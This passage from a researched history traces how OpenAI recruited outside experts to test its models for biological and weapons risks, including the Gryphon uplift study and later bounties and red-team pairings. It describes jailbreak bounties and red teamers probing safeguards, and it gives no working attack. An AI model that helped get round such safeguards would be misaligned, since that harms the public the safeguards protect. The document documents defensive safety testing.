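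Network members had to commit less time than the GPT-4 testers had. They might work only five hours in a year, and OpenAI would call on them at different stages of a model's development. It wanted people with demonstrated expertise, an interest in AI safety and no conflicts of interest, and it favoured applicants from varied countries and backgrounds who spoke more than one language. Experience with language models was helpful but not required. Experts who knew nobody at OpenAI could now apply by filling in a form.

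The call listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, biology and physics. It did not list biorisk or nuclear risks, which OpenAI had named in GPT-4's system card. OpenAI described the list as incomplete, so an anthrax specialist could still have applied under biology. OpenAI may have preferred not to advertise for weapons experts, since an open call could attract people with bad motives. It may also have planned to find them another way, because it was very probably already working with a biosecurity firm by the time applications closed.

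### Gryphon Scientific and the study of January 2024

That firm was Gryphon Scientific, and its work with OpenAI is the first clear case of recruitment from the biodefense network. Together they ran the experiment described in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which measured whether GPT-4 helped people find the information needed to make a biological weapon.

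Gryphon's biosecurity specialists designed the five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. They also wrote the marking scheme, trained the participants and handled informed consent through the firm's ethics board. A Gryphon expert with a doctorate in virology and more than ten years' experience assessing dual-use science marked the answers without knowing which participants had used GPT-4. A second outside expert checked the marks. OpenAI provided the models and wrote the training material on how to use them. Gryphon's Rocco Casagrande was one of the study's 13 authors.

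The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI wrote that "we sourced" both groups, but the authors came from both OpenAI and Gryphon, so it is unclear which organisation found the participants. Gryphon probably had more contacts among biologists. The students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than intended, and OpenAI said it would look for a different way to find students next time.

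Everyone had to be a US citizen or permanent resident, pass a criminal background check and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The biologists worked at a secure site, where staff took away their phones. Vetting this strict makes it hard to recruit widely. It would probably have excluded several people who tested GPT-4 in 2022, including Boru Gollo, the lawyer in Nairobi, and most of the group from Valencia.

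The study included the control group that the GPT-4 tests had apparently lacked. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. The biologists who got GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions.

On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift" and cautioned that a sample of 100 could reveal only very large effects. It also noted that such tests are designed to avoid false alarms, while missing a real danger may be the more serious mistake here.

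GPT-4 did not save the participants time, although testers in 2022 had reported that it sometimes saved them several hours. The two findings are compatible, because the study's tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each on average, too short to save hours on. But the reported time savings did not reappear when a separate group of specialists set the tasks.

How Gryphon and OpenAI came into contact is unknown. RAND, a research organisation, could have introduced them, but OpenAI could also have found Gryphon without help. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had read a draft of GPT-4's system card. In a statement published on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Casagrande described a study that RAND carried out with his team at Gryphon, in which groups planned a biological attack on paper. Those with a language model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but not on the science, though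 the sample was small. GPT-4's testers had noticed a similar pattern.

Gryphon's arrival is poor evidence about who tested GPT-4 on biology in 2022, because OpenAI had since adopted its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring dangerous capabilities before release, and had a team to carry it out. The study's standard version of GPT-4 dated from June 2023, so the sessions took place at least nine months after recruitment for the original tests began. None of the 41 named GPT-4 testers co-wrote the study or is thanked in it, although Sarah Shoker and Miles Brundage are thanked. If OpenAI had already had a trusted biodefense specialist in 2022, that person might be expected to appear in the study too. The lack of overlap is only weak evidence that OpenAI had no such specialist, because it did not name all the 2022 testers or any of the study's 100 participants.

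### Which contacts from 2022 lasted

OpenAI's next large group of testers worked on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can hold a spoken conversation. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the group had more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI listed the fields in which they said they had expertise, beginning with cognitive science, chemistry, biology, physics, computer science and steganography, the hiding of messages. The first nine fields match the first nine in the call for the Red Teaming Network, in the same order. OpenAI therefore probably drew many of these testers from the network, or at least reused its application form.

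Ciel Qi, who had tested GPT-4, returned as a tester, but the roster doesn't reliably show who tested for weapons risks. The instructions emphasized risks from audio, such as the model imitating a user's voice, so a chemist on the list may have worked on accents instead of weapons.

Outside testers had access to successive versions of o1, a family of models that work through a problem at length before answering, from early August to mid-September 2024. OpenAI worked with organisations as well as individuals. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists the natural sciences and the planning of real-world attacks among the subjects they covered. Ahmad and colleagues add that scientists judged how well the models could write protocols for biological experiments and deal with laboratory safety.

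Andrew White, the chemical engineer, was one of the returning testers. In its credits for o1, OpenAI thanked the outside testers as a group and named Lama Ahmad, Michael Lampe and Troy Peterson as the employees who ran the external red teaming. White's connection with the company may have lasted partly because Ahmad already knew his work from the GPT-4 tests.

By then White, an academic contact of OpenAI's, was head of science at FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for research. By 2024 OpenAI was using tests from both FutureHouse and Gryphon, a biodefense contractor. It ran an early version of o1 on a FutureHouse test about planning DNA cloning experiments and a Gryphon test about the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down. Nothing suggests that either organization had led OpenAI to the other.

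Jake Hecla, the nuclear engineer, also stayed in touch with OpenAI, or at least met some of its staff. He was one of 23 people who wrote the 2023 proceedings of a workshop on "confidence-building measures" for AI, which Ahmad and colleagues cite. The term comes from arms control and means steps, such as hotlines, that rival countries take to make an accidental war less likely. Shoker was the first author, and Andrew Reddie, the Berkeley specialist on nuclear weapons who had read a draft of GPT-4's system card, was the second. Brundage and Andrew Lohn, the tester from CSET, were also authors.

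This is the best evidence of a tie between Hecla and Shoker, the employee most likely to have looked for a nuclear specialist. It makes an introduction through arms-control circles more plausible than their shared field alone did, but that introduction is still an inference. The proceedings came out in 2023, after OpenAI had begun to recruit GPT-4's testers, so Shoker may have invited Hecla to the workshop because Hecla had already tested the model. Reddie could also have suggested Hecla for both the workshop and the testing.

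### Biological testing since 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines this level as the ability to give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. The following month ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in this area.

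OpenAI wrote that "early on" it had worked with leading experts on biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism, and with academic researchers. This remark fits the period of the Gryphon study better than the GPT-4 tests in 2022. The experts worked on a threat model, capability assessments and usage policies, and elsewhere in the announcement OpenAI described its efforts "over the past two years", which would begin in mid-2023.

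By 2025 several kinds of outsider were involved in OpenAI's work on biological risk.

| Who | Their part | How they came in |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of subject specialists | Tried their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | By invitation |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Created a virology test that outside evaluators used for GPT-5 | As an outside assessor; who made the first approach is unknown |
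| Biologists and professional red teamers | Tried to get past the safeguards, sometimes in pairs | Engaged by OpenAI; method of selection unknown |
| US and UK government AI institutes | Worked with OpenAI on biological safety | Government partnerships |
| Bounty participants | Looked for a way round GPT-5's safeguards | By application |

The panel's work most resembles what White and the others did in 2022. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the specialists used a version of the model that answered any request and invented their own scenarios, covering a plan from start to finish. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI collected the scores in surveys, which made the answers easier to compare than the testers' notes on GPT-4 would have been, but the experts still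 had to guess how a novice would cope. OpenAI did not name the panel's members in its account, so readers can't tell whether they came from universities, biodefense bodies or elsewhere.

OpenAI paired professional red teamers with biologists to address a problem that had been visible since 2022. It explained that most red teamers cannot judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous, and most biologists have little practice at getting round a model's safeguards. For GPT-4, three years earlier, White had supplied both kinds of knowledge himself.

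Working with institutions also changed who could choose the testers. OpenAI itself chose White to test GPT-4, but an institute can choose which of its staff do the testing, and OpenAI may have no say. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, neither of which existed in 2022, jointly tested o1 before its full release in December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. By June 2025 OpenAI counted both bodies, by then renamed, among its partners in biology. It had also studied the use of AI in laboratories with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American centre best known for nuclear weapons, and had invited government researchers and non-governmental organisations to a biodefense summit that July.

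In its review of 2025, SecureBio reported that it had assessed models for leading AI developers before release, licensed its tests to several of those developers, and won a biology contract from the US institute. It did not name the developers in that review. Working for both companies and government probably makes introductions easier, since a developer is likely to notice a non-profit that does good work for a government body. It also means that an evaluation by a company's contractor and one by a government may rely on some of the same specialists.

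The terms of these engagements help explain why so little is known about them. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 make the terms of the agreement confidential and require assessors to submit their findings for approval before publishing them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. The earlier agreements that White, Kaszeta and Hecla signed may have been stricter or looser.

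OpenAI also went back to open applications. Its *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to examine its next models. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) sought people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, so someone could qualify without knowing any biology. Participants were asked to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten forbidden questions. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reported that OpenAI ran another bounty for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with $25,000 for the first complete success. That is several times the typical fee for testing GPT-4, but most entrants can expect to earn nothing.

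At some point OpenAI decided it needed a weapons expert on staff to run this work. In an undated job advertisement, *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI asks for "broad and deep" expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The specialist would write test scenarios, judge bounty entries that require knowledge of biology and manage relations with outside researchers. Shoker was the only employee credited with comparable work for GPT-4.

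Software has taken over part of the testing too. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts intended to draw out harmful answers about biology, violence and cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not been used in Astra's training, to test whether Astra could resist unfamiliar tricks. Such a test measures how often a model refuses, but not whether its answers would work in a laboratory. Ahmad and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that, as models improved, people would need more and more knowledge to judge whether answers would work.
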